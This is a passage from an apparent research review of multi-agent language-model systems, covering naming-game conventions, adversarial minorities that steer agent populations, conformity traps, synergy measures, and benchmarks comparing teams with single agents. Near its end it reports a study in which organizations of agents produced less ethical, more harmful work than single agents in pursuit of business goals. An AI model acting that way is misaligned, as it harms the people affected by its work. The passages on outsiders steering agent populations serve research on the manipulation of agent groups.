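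Larger populations were more predictable. A few lucky matches early on can decide the outcome in a small group, but luck averages out as the group grows, so the same word wins every time. With GPT-4o agents choosing between "White" and "African", the share of runs that ended on "African" rose from 62.6 percent to 72.0, 98.1 and 100 percent as the population grew. The size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. However, for two of the word pairs, large Llama populations often failed to settle on either word.

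### Committed minorities

Flint Ashery and colleagues also tested how firmly a population holds to its convention. They filled every agent's memory with successful games that used one letter, then added a "committed minority" of agents that always played the other letter. If the minority is large enough, ordinary agents fail so often with the old letter that the whole population switches. If it is too small, the population ends up mixed, because the committed agents never switch.

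In similar experiments with people, the tipping point is about 25 percent of the group. With language models, it depended on both the model and the letter. Overturning the letter that a population would have favored anyway took a larger share of committed agents. The tipping point ranged from 2 percent in Llama 3 populations, or one agent in 48, to 67 percent in Llama 2 populations. Llama 3.1 populations that started on the less favored letter abandoned it even without committed agents.

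The committed agents show how easily an outsider could steer a population, but they provide little evidence on whether a population develops aims of its own, because the researchers chose the new letter and programmed the agents to stick to it.

### Did the models already know the game?

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, doubt that anything in these experiments emerged spontaneously. They point out that the simulation code cuts an agent's list of words down to the one that last matched, as in the mathematical model, so it is trivial that the agent repeats that word. They also worry more generally that the models' training data includes research on coordination games, so the agents may only be reproducing a result from that research. They showed the instructions to 14 models, ten times each. Most of the models recognized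 a coordination game and answered that the best move after a success is to repeat it. Fewer, though still many, could predict the game's outcome.

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, defend the deletion rule as a standard part of the game. They say the result that needs explaining is how pairs that have settled on different words end up sharing one. They also asked the models whether they were playing against one player or a whole population, and the models always answered that it was one player. An agent that kept using its first successful word, as models recommend for a two-player game, would make agreement across the population harder.

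Barrie and Törnberg make the stronger case about agreement itself. Repeating what worked is an obvious strategy whether or not a model has read about it, and the mathematical version shows that agents need little more than that to agree. Their objection is much weaker against the collective bias. A model would not learn from papers on coordination games to favor M over Q after a particular pair of failures, nor would Llama 3.1 learn from them to abandon a working convention for another. Flint Ashery and colleagues also found biased agreement when they replaced the letters with random six-character strings and reworded the prompt.

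### How many agents can agree

Agents in the naming game earn points for matching, but those in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024; revised version in *Science Advances*, 2026) do not. They choose between two meaningless options, such as "k" and "z". At each step the program picks one agent, shows it which option each of the others supports, and asks which it wants to support. Agents have no memory of earlier steps, and nobody tells them to agree. Half of the agents start with each option, and the program keeps swapping the two labels so that a preference for one letter can't decide the outcome.

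Most of the ten models, drawn from the GPT, Claude and Llama families, tended to follow the majority. De Marzo and colleagues describe the state of a group by m, the number of agents on the first option minus the number on the second, divided by the size of the group. It is 0 when the group is evenly split and 1 or −1 when it is unanimous. The probability that an agent picks the first option is then close to

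P(m) = ½ × [1 + tanh(β × m)]

The function tanh rises in an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1. Only the number β, the "majority force", differs between models. If β is 0, an agent ignores the others and picks either option with equal probability. Suppose 60 percent of the group supports the first option, so m is 0.2. An agent with a β of 1 picks that option about 60 percent of the time, which only maintains the majority. With a β of 3, it does so 77 percent of the time, and the majority grows. A group can therefore build a lasting majority only if β is above 1.

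The formula fitted every model well except GPT-3.5 Turbo, which sometimes went against small majorities. The same formula describes a magnet in the Curie-Weiss model, a simple account of magnetism in which each atom points up or down and is influenced by the average direction of all the others. In that model, β is the inverse of temperature, so atoms in a hot magnet flip at random and their directions cancel out, while atoms in a cool one line up. The comparison is useful mainly because physicists have already worked out when such a system will line up and how long it takes.

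Unanimity needs a stronger force than a lasting majority does. Even when everybody else agrees, an agent still picks the other option with a probability of about e^(−2β). With a β of 2 that is 1.8 percent, or about one dissenter at any time in a group of 50, and chance will soon produce a moment with none. In a group of 1,000, the same β leaves about 18 dissenters, and the group will almost never reach a moment without any. The threshold lies roughly where the expected number of dissenters is one, which gives

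β = ½ × ln N

for a group of N agents. For 1,000 agents that is about 3.5. Above the threshold, the time to reach unanimity grows slowly with the size of the group, and below it the time grows exponentially.

In most models, β also fell as the group grew. Larger groups therefore need a stronger force but have a weaker one, and at some critical size the force drops below what the group needs. De Marzo and colleagues estimated this size at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest group they tried. Across models, the critical size grew exponentially with the score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones might agree in still larger groups, though the trend may not continue. The evidence for the largest groups is also thin,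 since the time to agreement for 1,000 GPT-4 Turbo agents was measured in a single run.

The limit applies only to complete agreement. A thousand agents with a β of 2 would have about 98 percent on one side, which for many purposes is a consensus. In one demonstration, the program split 150 Llama 3 agents into smaller and smaller groups, dividing any group that had not become unanimous in the time allowed, until the groups were stable. Wu and Xiao, in their work on which social mechanisms survive as groups grow, warn that a fixed time limit can make a slow process look like a failed one.

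The naming game has no comparable limit, and populations of thousands usually settled on one word. This is probably because each agent reads its last five games however large the population is, while an agent in the majority experiment has to read a list that grows with the group.

AlphaGalileo's press release about the study, *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus*, compares these sizes with Dunbar's number, the 150 to 200 people with whom a person can keep up social ties without rigid rules. It concludes that language models are much better than people at reaching a shared solution. The comparison is hard to accept because Dunbar's number counts relationships, which take years to build and effort to maintain, whereas the agents received a complete list of everyone's choices and had nothing at stake. *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them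 To* (Öz, 2026) reports De Marzo as saying that the results show "a basic ingredient is in place" but not that agents can work together on complex tasks.

### Majorities that outlast their cause

The two options in that experiment meant nothing. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, repeated it with options that agents care about, using nine models and 100 pairs of opinions. An agent's choice now depends on its own leaning, h, as well as on the majority:

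P(m) = ½ × [1 + tanh(β × (m + h))]

If h is large, the group ends up where its members lean, whatever the starting point. If h is small and β is large, the group can get stuck on the option its members lean against. Fifty agents running on Gemma 3 27B always came to favor "gender self-identification" over "biological sex classification" when they started evenly split. When 45 of the 50 started on the second option, the group stayed there in nearly every run. With "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels", the Gemma agents always moved to renewable energy. Groups of Gemma agents could get stuck on the option their members lean against for more than 60 percent of the pairs of options, and groups of ChatGPT agents for 30 percent.

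De Marzo and colleagues call the trapped state "collective misalignment", meaning that the group holds the opposite of what it would have chosen from an even split. The term doesn't imply that the group's view is wrong or harmful.

A group can also keep an opinion that outsiders pushed it into. When De Marzo and colleagues added 35 stubborn agents to 50 ordinary ones, the group changed sides on the question of gender and did not change back after the stubborn agents left. On renewable energy, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect. Two groups with the same members can thus hold opposite views because of their different pasts, even though no agent remembers anything. The researchers describe this as collective memory without individual memory. The past is stored in the list of opinions that the program shows to each agent, much as it would be in a shared file. In their summary, the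 researchers refer to "small numbers" of adversarial agents, but 35 is not small beside 50. The tipping point does vary with the model and the question.

### Guessing a hidden sum

Agents in these experiments end up alike, but a group may also have properties of its own because its members differ in complementary ways. Riedl (2025) tried to measure this in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*. Ten agents each name a whole number from 0 to 50, trying to make the sum match a hidden target. They don't know how many other agents there are or what the others guessed, and after each round they learn only whether the sum was too high or too low.

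The natural strategy is to halve the remaining range each time, but it fails if every agent uses it. Ten agents that always make the same guess can only reach totals that are multiples of ten. If the target is 87, they alternate forever between all guessing 8, which totals 80, and all guessing 9, which totals 90. They need a mix such as seven nines and three eights, so some agents must raise their guess while others don't, and they can't discuss who should. In a first set of 7,150 games with GPT-4.1, each extra member lowered the odds of success by about 8 percent.

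#### The test

Riedl's test compares how well the group's current state predicts its next state with how well the individual members predict it. The group signal V is the sum of the guesses minus the target. Each agent's own state X is its guess minus an equal share of the target. The score is

S = I(V now; V next) − [I(X₁ now; V next) + … + I(X₁₀ now; V next)]

Here I(A; B) is the mutual information between A and B, the number of bits by which knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. Riedl sorted all the values into just "high" and "low", so the uncertainty about V is at most about one bit.

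The puzzle in which three agents each hold a random 0 or 1 shows roughly how the score works. Let V be whether the sum of the digits is odd, and suppose the agents keep changing their digits but V never changes. Knowing V now tells you its next value, which is worth one bit. No single digit tells you anything about V, so the score is 1 − 0 = 1. Now suppose ten agents always make the same guess. If V is fully predictable, each agent's guess predicts it as well as V does, so the score is 1 − 10 = −9. A positive score means that the group signal contains information that the members' separate states do not. A negative score is less conclusive, because the formula subtracts overlapping information once for every agent that has it.

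Because of this overlap, Riedl also used partial information decomposition, which splits the information two sources give about an outcome into unique, redundant and synergistic parts. Unique information is in only one source, redundant information is in both, and synergistic information appears only when the two are combined, like the digits in the puzzle. Riedl measured how much synergistic information each pair of agents had about its own next two guesses and took the median over all pairs. Riedl also measured how much any three agents' guesses together revealed about the group's next error, and treats this as a sign that the agents are working toward the common result.

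In short games, chance patterns make the information look larger than it is, so Riedl recomputed every score on shuffled data. One method swaps the guesses among the agents within each round, which leaves the sum unchanged but destroys any lasting roles. Another reorders blocks of rounds, which breaks the links between one stretch of play and the next. The real score counts only if it exceeds what the shuffled data produce. Riedl also subtracted the behavior of mechanical agents that all halve the range and never adapt to one another.

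#### Three conditions

Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents in each of three conditions. In the plain condition, agents read the rules and the advice to halve the range. In the persona condition, each agent also received a short invented biography, such as one about a Serbian quantum engineer who volunteers as a coding mentor. In the third condition, agents with personas also had to think about what others might guess.

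| Result | Plain | Personas | Personas and thinking about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups with significant synergy between pairs | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| p-value for a positive group-signal score | below 10⁻¹⁵ | below 10⁻⁶ | 0.02 |
| What three agents reveal about the group's next error | nothing detectable | nothing detectable | clearly above zero |
| Groups with stable differences between agents | fewest | more | most |

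Plain groups thus had synergy, meaning that agents' guesses were linked in ways that no single agent's record would reveal, but these links did not steer the group toward the target. Personas gave agents lasting habits, such as regularly guessing lower than the others, but which personas they had made no detectable difference. Only the agents that thought about others were both different from one another and jointly informative about the group's result. In one of these groups, an agent reasoned that others might round the midpoint up, so it rounded down.

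The evidence for synergy is uneven. Only about 3.5 percent of individual groups passed the group-signal test at the 5 percent level, no more than chance would produce, so the case for synergy depends on the typical score across all the groups. When Riedl sorted guesses into three levels instead of two, the results of the pair test depended on the correction. With simple trends over time removed, the plain and persona groups passed and the groups that thought about others did not. With the mechanical agents' behavior subtracted, only the groups that thought about others passed. Riedl reasonably trusts the second correction more because it is specific to this game, but a finding that changes with the correction needs replication on other tasks.

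Success rates did not differ significantly between the three conditions. Riedl found that neither synergy nor redundancy predicted a group's success by itself, but the two together did (p = 0.014), and each increased the benefit of the other by an estimated 27 percent. Riedl interprets this to mean that groups do well when their members share an aim (redundancy) but take different roles (synergy). To make the groups comparable, Riedl measured both quantities over the first ten rounds. About 23 percent of groups had already finished by then, so Riedl corrected statistically for their absence. A separate analysis of whether thinking about others raises success by raising synergy fell just short of significance (p = 0.053).

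Personas raised the success rate in all four of the other models, for instance from 60 to 75 percent with Gemini 2.0 Flash, but adding the instruction to think about others then lowered it in three of them. Qwen3 agents sometimes reasoned in endless loops. When told that 8 was too low and 9 too high, they reread the instructions to look for a mistake instead of concluding that other agents had changed their guesses. Riedl had to add a line telling them to repeat their last guess if they kept reconsidering.

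None of this shows that a team beats a single agent, and Riedl says the paper does not try to establish that. On this task a team would lose to one agent that controlled the whole sum, because that agent could find any number from 0 to 500 in at most nine guesses by halving the range. The game is difficult only because Riedl divided the sum among ten agents that cannot talk to each other.

### Should every claim of emergence face such a test?

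Riedl and Rosas argue that when a team outperforms its members, researchers often say the whole is more than the sum of its parts without giving a testable definition. They propose calling a system's behavior emergent only if it carries synergistic information about outcomes that matter for the task. This definition would exclude groups that succeed because of one strong member, whose information is unique, or because many members know the same thing.

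Their proposal would improve on the loose usage, but two careful analysts could still reach different verdicts on the same team. For two sources, the decomposition has four unknown amounts and only three equations, so an analyst has to add a definition of redundancy. Several definitions exist, some of their requirements contradict one another, and Riedl and Rosas accept that none is best for every purpose. The number of amounts also grows so fast as agents are added that a complete decomposition is out of reach for six or more. Researchers then have to use pairs or triples, as Riedl did, and may miss properties that only the full group has.

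### Whether a convention or a synergy score amounts to a goal

A convention resembles a collective goal in some ways. No agent has instructions to use "M", and a population pushed away from a favored letter tends to return to it. In a sense, the majorities in De Marzo's experiments even persist through a complete change of members, because agents without memory are no different from newcomers each time they choose.

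The naming-game population's return to M does not show that it wants M, since a marble pushed up the side of a bowl also returns to the bottom. The agents return to M because it earns them points with the next partner and the model's habits tilt them toward it. Once we know those habits, assuming that the population wants M predicts nothing further. The agents also give up nothing for the convention, since matching earns them points. Flint Ashery and colleagues noticed that agents sometimes treated their partner as an opponent and accepted a loss in order to hurt its score, which we would not expect from members of a group with a common purpose. In the majority experiment, agents have no task of their own to sacrifice.

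Synergy is even further from being a goal. A light that is on when exactly one of two switches is up has perfect synergy, since you can't tell whether it is on from either switch alone, but the circuit has no goal. Riedl similarly notes that such structure arises in very simple systems and implies no sophisticated cognition. A group can also have a goal without synergy. If ten agents all abandoned their assignments to pursue the same plan in the same way, you could predict what the others were about to do from any one of them, and Riedl's main score would be strongly negative.

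In the guessing game, every prompt told agents to help their group reach the mystery number. In the third condition, Riedl also told them to consider what roles others might be playing and to adjust their guesses to "complement the group". These agents worked out for themselves who would guess high and who would guess low, which is a real achievement of coordination, but the prompt had given them the goal.

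A modified naming game could test more directly whether the group has a goal. It could offer each agent a private bonus for choosing a letter other than the common one, larger than anything the agent could earn by matching. Agents that only maximize points would abandon the convention. If the agents kept to it despite earning fewer points, and also got newcomers to follow it, the population would begin to look as if it had a goal of its own.

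## Benchmarks that compare a team with a single agent

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with an agreed way of scoring them. Giving the same tasks to a single agent and to a team is the most direct test of whether a group outperforms its members. The main difficulty is accounting for the computing budget, as an early result from industry shows.

In June 2025 Anthropic described a research system in which a lead agent sends out several others to search in parallel. The company reported that the system did about 90 percent better than a single agent on an internal test, and that such systems use about 15 times as many tokens as a chat. Because a single agent also uses more tokens than a chat, these figures don't show how many more tokens the team used than the single agent. Tran and Kiela cite Anthropic as crediting much of the gain to extra computing. A fairer comparison would have been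 with a single agent given the team's token budget, or with several agents that search separately and submit the best report.

### 260 configurations

Kim and colleagues at Google and MIT tried to hold the budget constant and vary only how the agents were organized. *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026) is the broadest comparison of this kind. It covers nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, ranging from GPT-5-nano to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all now at least a year old. The researchers tested each model as a single agent and in the four kinds of team described earlier: independent, centralized (with an orchestrator), peer-to-peer and hybrid. They ran all nine models on four of the six benchmarks and eight models on the other two, for a total of 260 configurations.

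| Benchmark | Task | Single agent's score | Change with an independent team | Change with an orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Work of a junior financial analyst | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding facts across many web documents | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
| Terminal-Bench | Technical jobs at a command line | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing real bugs in software | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
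| PlanCraft | Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |
| Workbench | Common office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |

The changes are relative to the single agent's score. The gain of 80.8 percent is a rise from 34.9 to 63.1 percent, and the loss of 70.0 percent is a fall from 56.8 to 17.0 percent. Peer-to-peer teams did best on Workbench (+5.6 percent) and BrowseComp-Plus (+9.2 percent). The average change across all benchmarks and kinds of team was −0.3 percent, but individual results included very large gains and losses. On the two programming benchmarks, each configuration attempted only 20 tasks, so the scores are uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way and the small differences there mean little.

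Every configuration had the same prompts, tools and cap on total steps, but computing was matched only loosely. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, point out that Kim and colleagues matched reasoning tokens only on average, at about 4,800 per attempt, and described no limit for individual tasks. A single agent took about 7 turns per task, and a team with an orchestrator took about 28. Because the teams tended to use more computing, the results where they did worse than a single agent are more convincing than those where they did better.

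The execution traces suggest why the results for finance and crafting differed so much. On a finance question, the lone agent searched for merger news, then company filings, and used up its turns going through sources one at a time. In the team, one agent covered regulatory news, another the filings and a third the effects on the company's operations, and the orchestrator combined their findings. Independent teams, whose members never communicate, achieved about 70 percent of the orchestrated team's gain, so most of the benefit came from covering more material in parallel.

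Little of a crafting task can be done in parallel, because each step depends on the one before. A lone agent making a diorite wall looked up the recipe, placed the blocks and crafted the wall in three turns. The team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. But the lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the third agent's work was necessary. The agents' messages to each other used up budget they needed for reasoning.

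Adding agents makes this worse. Kim and colleagues fitted the number of turns T to the number of agents n:

T = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

This predicts about 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten. They conclude that beyond three or four agents, each member has too little budget left to think well. Their test of larger teams is less clear-cut, because teams running on the weaker Gemini 2.0 Flash kept improving up to seven agents.

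### The 45 percent threshold

Kim and colleagues' best-known finding is that teams stop helping once a single agent solves more than about 45 percent of the tasks. The proposed explanation is that if a single agent already solves, for example, 90 of 100 tasks, a team can gain at most ten more, but coordination adds overhead to all 100.

The number comes from a regression, a formula fitted to all 260 configurations. In that formula, the effect of adding agents is proportional to

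0.040 − 0.236 × b

where b is how far the single agent's score lies above the average, in standard deviations. The effect reaches zero at b = 0.17, which corresponds to a score of about 45 percent. The location is uncertain, because the 0.040 is itself statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The benchmark averages fit the rule fairly well. On each of the three benchmarks where the single agent scored below 45 percent, at least one kind of team did better. That was true of only one of the three where it scored above 45 percent. But the single agent's scores on PlanCraft and Workbench are only six points apart, and the best team did 39 percent worse than the single agent on PlanCraft and 5.6 percent better on Workbench. How well a task divides into separate parts clearly matters more here than the threshold, and Kim and colleagues also treat it as decisive.

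The statistical support is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. Configurations on the same benchmark resemble one another, so the 260 data points are closer to six independent groups. When Kim and colleagues corrected for this, the term for extra agents becoming less useful as b rises was no longer significant. They still call the threshold their most robust finding because the single agent's score remained a significant predictor. But its coefficient is positive, which means that all systems tend to score higher where a single agent does, and that would be true whether or not teams stop helping.

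They also tested the rule on 16 pairings of model and benchmark, and it correctly predicted whether the best team would beat the single agent in 15. Yang and Shi simulated this test and found that, with only 20 tasks per pairing, a score of 15 out of 16 would occur in about 4 percent of runs even if returns really did fall with ability. The result may therefore be partly due to luck.

### How errors grow

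According to Kim and colleagues, independent teams amplify errors by a factor of 17.2, while teams with an orchestrator amplify them by a factor of 4.4. Peer-to-peer teams (7.8) and hybrids (5.1) fall in between. Nobody checks the work of an independent team, so one agent's wrong figure goes straight into the combined report. An orchestrator reads the workers' results before combining them and can catch some mistakes. In 24.1 percent of cases, independent teams left out facts they had already established, compared with 8.3 percent for teams with an orchestrator.

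The figure of 17.2 is an estimate, based on the tokens in execution traces, of how much extra work results from coordination failures. It can't be a failure rate, because a single agent already failed about 53 percent of the tasks, so no team could fail 17 times as often. Teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as single agents. Independent teams have the highest figure, which is odd because the same study records no coordination failures in them. Error amplification also had no detectable effect on performance once the regression included the other measures. The ranking is plausible, since checking should help, but the ratio of 17.2 to 4.4 is a poor guide to how reliable a team will be.

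### How much the formula explains

The full regression uses 20 parameters to predict a configuration's score from the model's general ability, the number of tools and agents, the single agent's score, and measures of coordination such as overhead. Kim and colleagues tested it by repeatedly fitting it to four fifths of the configurations and predicting the remaining fifth. The cross-validated R² was 0.373, which means the regression accounts for a little over a third of the variation in scores. Its typical error is only about 21 percent smaller than the error from always guessing the average.

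Most of that comes from basic facts about the model and the task. A version that used only the model's ability, the number of tools and the number of agents reached 0.360. The coordination measures could hardly have added much, because each has a single value for each kind of team, the same on every benchmark, and so gives no more information than the team's label.

The claim that teams suffer most on tasks with many tools rests on this formula, but the formula implies something closer to the opposite. Its coefficient on efficiency multiplied by the number of tools is negative. Taken literally, this means that more efficient systems lose ground as the number of tools grows, and the single agent is the most efficient system. The raw scores don't support the claim either. Peer-to-peer teams beat the single agent on Workbench, which has 16 tools, while teams with an orchestrator lost badly on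 Terminal-Bench, which has two.

The formula is better at ranking the arrangements. It picked the best of the five for 87 percent of the held-out configurations, compared with 54 percent for a model based only on the language model's ability and 20 percent for chance. But those configurations came from the same six benchmarks used to fit the formula, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that it predicts absolute scores poorly on new benchmarks. It is therefore most useful for tasks that closely resemble one of the six.

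### Agents that serve customers

In all six benchmarks the agent receives a task and then works without a user. Yang and Shi tested the 45 percent rule in customer service, where the customer reveals information a little at a time. They registered their plan in advance and kept a public log of changes.

The study used τ²-bench, a benchmark of conversations with airline, retail and telecom customers. Another language model played the customer. The single agent handled everything. In the team, an orchestrator talked to the customer, a second agent made all changes to the database, and a third advised on company policy. Six models, mostly small, attempted 50 tasks three times each in most domains. Including side experiments, the study ran about 7,950 conversations.

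Yang and Shi ran the single agent first and measured the 75th percentile of the tokens it used per conversation. They then allowed the team four times that number. They counted only the tokens that the agents wrote. In a pilot, the single agent had read 57 tokens for each one it wrote, so including the tokens read would mostly have penalized the team for showing the same instructions to several agents.

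Thirteen pairings of model and domain passed the checks for mechanical faults. The team did worse than the single agent in twelve and tied in one, with a weighted average loss of 28 points in the main analysis. Gemini 3 Flash solved 91.3 percent of telecom tasks alone and 10.7 percent as a team. The threshold rule predicted that the team would win in the two pairings where the single agent scored clearly below 45 percent. The team lost both, scoring 19.3 percent against the single agent's 32.7 in one and 12.0 percent against 34.0 in the other. The rule correctly predicted the results of the ten pairings above the threshold, but a simpler rule that the single agent always wins predicts the same ten results.

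About three quarters of the average loss came from conversations in which the team ran out of budget. When Yang and Shi removed the budget limit for three weak pairings, the team at best tied the single agent, and in one pairing it needed 5.5 times as many tokens to do so. The policy advisor and the division of duties were supposed to prevent wrongful changes to the database. Such changes occurred in 55 of 1,950 conversations with the single agent and 43 with the team, a difference that chance could easily explain. Failures to make a necessary change rose from 126 with the single agent to 268 with the team.

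The team had a serious design fault, however. Its orchestrator could not see the descriptions of the tools it was ordering the database agent to use, and 13 percent of its orders named a tool that didn't exist. The database agent carried out only 25 percent of the orders exactly as written, while the registered plan required 90 percent. A repair raised this to 72 percent in a small trial, but Yang and Shi did not rerun the experiment with it, which they report as a departure from their plan. Some of the 28 points are therefore due to this fault.

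Yang and Shi also had one agent go through the team's cycle of planning and reviewing in a single memory, with the same ceiling. On the two weakest pairings, this agent solved 36.0 and 27.3 percent of the tasks, while the team solved 12.0 and 19.3 percent. It did about as well as the ordinary single agent, so the planning routine was not what hurt the team. The team did worse either because it divided the work or because its planner, unlike this agent, could not see the tools.

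It is still unclear whether teams help less as models improve. A gain is the team's score minus the single agent's, so a lucky single-agent score makes the gain look smaller. Gains plotted against single-agent scores will therefore slope downward even if ability makes no difference. Yang and Shi avoided this problem by rating each model on the other two domains. They found a slope of −0.41, with a 95 percent interval from −1.51 to +0.68, which is compatible with either a steep decline or no decline. When a different model played the simulated customer, the one tie became a 10-point gain for the team.

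### Can messages only lose information?

Tran and Kiela's argument that a lone agent with all the information could always imitate a team rests on the data processing inequality, a theorem that processing cannot add information. They apply it to errors as well. If Pₑ(X) is the lowest error rate that any method could achieve when it sees only X, the full context C and the messages M satisfy

Pₑ(C) ≤ Pₑ(M)

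The theorem applies only when the messages come entirely from information the lone agent also has. The finance teams in Kim and colleagues' study did not meet this condition, because their members searched different sources and found facts that a lone agent with a few turns would never have read. Their gains are therefore consistent with the theorem.

The ideal reader that the theorem assumes also has unlimited computing, so the proof doesn't include a token budget. The theorem also applies to a single model's own notes, which derive from the question and cannot contain more information about the answer than the question does. Yet models answer much better after writing out their reasoning, because writing lets them do work that they can't do in one step. Messages between agents might help for the same reason. The argument rules out an advantage in information for the team, but experiments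 have to test whether the team has an advantage in computing.

Tran and Kiela's equal-budget experiments used four models and five team designs, including debate, a chain of agents that each take one step, and parallel agents with different roles. The scores below are averages over all four models and two question sets.

| Cap on reasoning tokens | Single agent | Best of the five team designs |
|---|---|---|
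| 100 | 29.0% | 37.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 38.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 38.8% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 40.3% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 42.0% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 42.3% |

The teams' lead at 100 tokens comes mostly from the two Gemini models and is probably an artifact. Gemini does not keep exactly to a requested token limit, and a team that calls it several times gets more reasoning from it than a single call does. The single agent's advantage is largest at moderate budgets, where splitting the tokens among several agents leaves each with too few. With plenty of tokens the two do about equally well, although the single agent typically uses fewer.

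Single agents and teams also fail on different questions. Of 1,175 questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted, only the single agent was right on 124 and only the chain of agents was right on 72. Always picking the correct answer when either had one would have scored 39 percent, compared with 33 percent for the single agent and 29 percent for the chain.

Tran and Kiela also tested their prediction that teams would catch up when a single agent reads its context poorly. They replaced a share of the words in the context with random ones. The single agent was still ahead when 30 percent were replaced, but the team was clearly better at 70 percent. When they added irrelevant sentences instead, the single agent led throughout. The team's advantage is therefore a fairly narrow exception, since real documents are more likely to contain irrelevant passages than random words.

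A single agent can often do the work of a whole team. Li (2026), in *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*, rewrote three small teams as instructions for one agent, which performed each role in turn within a single model call. Accuracy went from 94 to 92 percent on school mathematics and from 84 to 88 percent on questions that combine facts, while token use fell by more than half. Both versions scored 100 percent on a programming test, but Li checked only that the code was valid Python, not that it worked. According to Li, a team can be rewritten this way only if its agents can take turns, share one history and run on the same model. The method fails for teams that rely on independent attempts, private information or opposing aims.

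### Teams that a program designs

The studies so far used teams designed by people. In *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*, Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested six systems that build a team automatically, for example by trying out many arrangements and keeping those that score well. They compared these systems with self-consistency, a vote among five answers, and concluded that automatic teams consistently do worse while costing up to ten times as much.

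Their results with GPT-5, the strongest OpenAI model they used, are more mixed. The table shows the best automatic team on each test, which overstates how well these teams would do in practice, because nobody would know in advance which one to choose.

| Test | Vote over five answers | Best automatic team |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 87.4%, $46 | 87.0%, $39 |
| HLE-Maths (very hard mathematics) | 33.9%, $116 | 38.2%, $1,288 |
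| SWE-Bench Lite (software repair) | 57.1%, $286 | 56.0%, $227 |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 83.9%, $67 | 81.6%, $126 |

The best team was slightly worse than the vote on three tests and somewhat better on the hard mathematics, where another automatic team scored 37.6 percent for only $147. The costs include the search for a good design, and a company that used the team on thousands of questions would pay for that search only once. The comparison also slightly favors the baseline because it uses the baseline's best observed score. Jwalapuram and colleagues are right that these systems rarely justify their price, but their "consistently" is too strong.

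The evidence about what the teams actually did is more persuasive. One system assembles experts to discuss a question, but with GPT-5 they agreed unanimously at once in more than 90 percent of cases. With GPT-4o, replacing the experts with identical general assistants raised accuracy slightly, from 53.4 to 54.4 percent. Another system searches for sophisticated workflows, but half of the 14 it settled on just ran one prompt three times and combined the answers, a method known as self-consistency. In a third system, a verifier chooses among the answers from successive rounds. It mostly chose early ones, and the rounds of extra teamwork supplied less than 15 percent of the final answers.

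Jwalapuram and colleagues then wrote 588 problems designed to suit a team. Each contains tables of share prices and the trades of two to six investors, and asks which investor could first (or last) have reached a given profit or loss. The calculations for different investors are independent, so agents can do them in parallel. With GPT-5, the vote got 57.0 percent right, and the best automatic team got 63.0 percent at nearly twice the cost. The researchers' hand-designed team got 96.5 percent and cost $555, against $478 for the vote.

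This is the largest gain at a similar cost in any of these studies, and it supports Kim and colleagues' view that teams do well on work that divides cleanly. It is less clear that the gain required several agents. In the handmade team, one agent turned the problem into a structured list. Ordinary code then sent small pieces to other agents for lookup and arithmetic, and compared the investors. The single agent had to do everything from the full text, without that code. The study did not include a single agent that followed the same script one investor at a time. Li's results suggest that such an agent might do nearly as well, but more slowly. The design also depended on a capable model. With GPT-4o, the handmade team scored 22.6 percent and the vote scored 22.1 percent.

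### More effective and less ethical

A benchmark score reflects only the qualities that the benchmark measures. *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026) compared single agents with organizations of agents on consultancy and software tasks, scoring the same work both for how well it served a business goal and for its ethics. On average, the organizations scored significantly higher on the business goals and lower on ethics, even when the researchers had built them from agents aligned to behave ethically.

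Part of the gap comes from refusals, because single agents declined harmful requests more often and a refusal received a perfect ethics score. Apart from refusals, single agents still produced substantially less harmful work than organizations did from identical inputs. The researchers worried that the language model grading the work might reward cautious wording, so they also asked people to rate the proposals. The human raters agreed that the organizations' proposals were less ethical, giving them an average of 0.38 on a normalized scale, below the single agents' average.

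The agents showed less restraint together than alone, but this does not give the organizations a goal of their own, because the business goal was in the assignment. One possible reason is that dividing a task hides its harm, since an agent that only writes a pricing formula may never see whom the prices will hurt. Another is that several agents consider more options, and some of the most profitable ones are unethical. If the second explanation is right, a lone agent that drafts many proposals and submits the one with the highest business score should become less ethical in the same way.

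## Tests of pooling knowledge and deferring to experts

A benchmark score seldom shows why a team did well or badly. When a team fails although one member knew the answer, that member may not have shared it, or the others may have heard it and chosen a different one. Researchers can tell these failures apart by deciding in advance what each agent knows.

### Teams with an expert

In the study that the at-least-one-correct bound comes from, Pappu and colleagues put agents in teams of four with no roles and no leader. Each agent first answered alone. The agents then stated their answers, discussed them for four rounds in a random speaking order, and answered again. The team's answer was the majority vote of these final answers.

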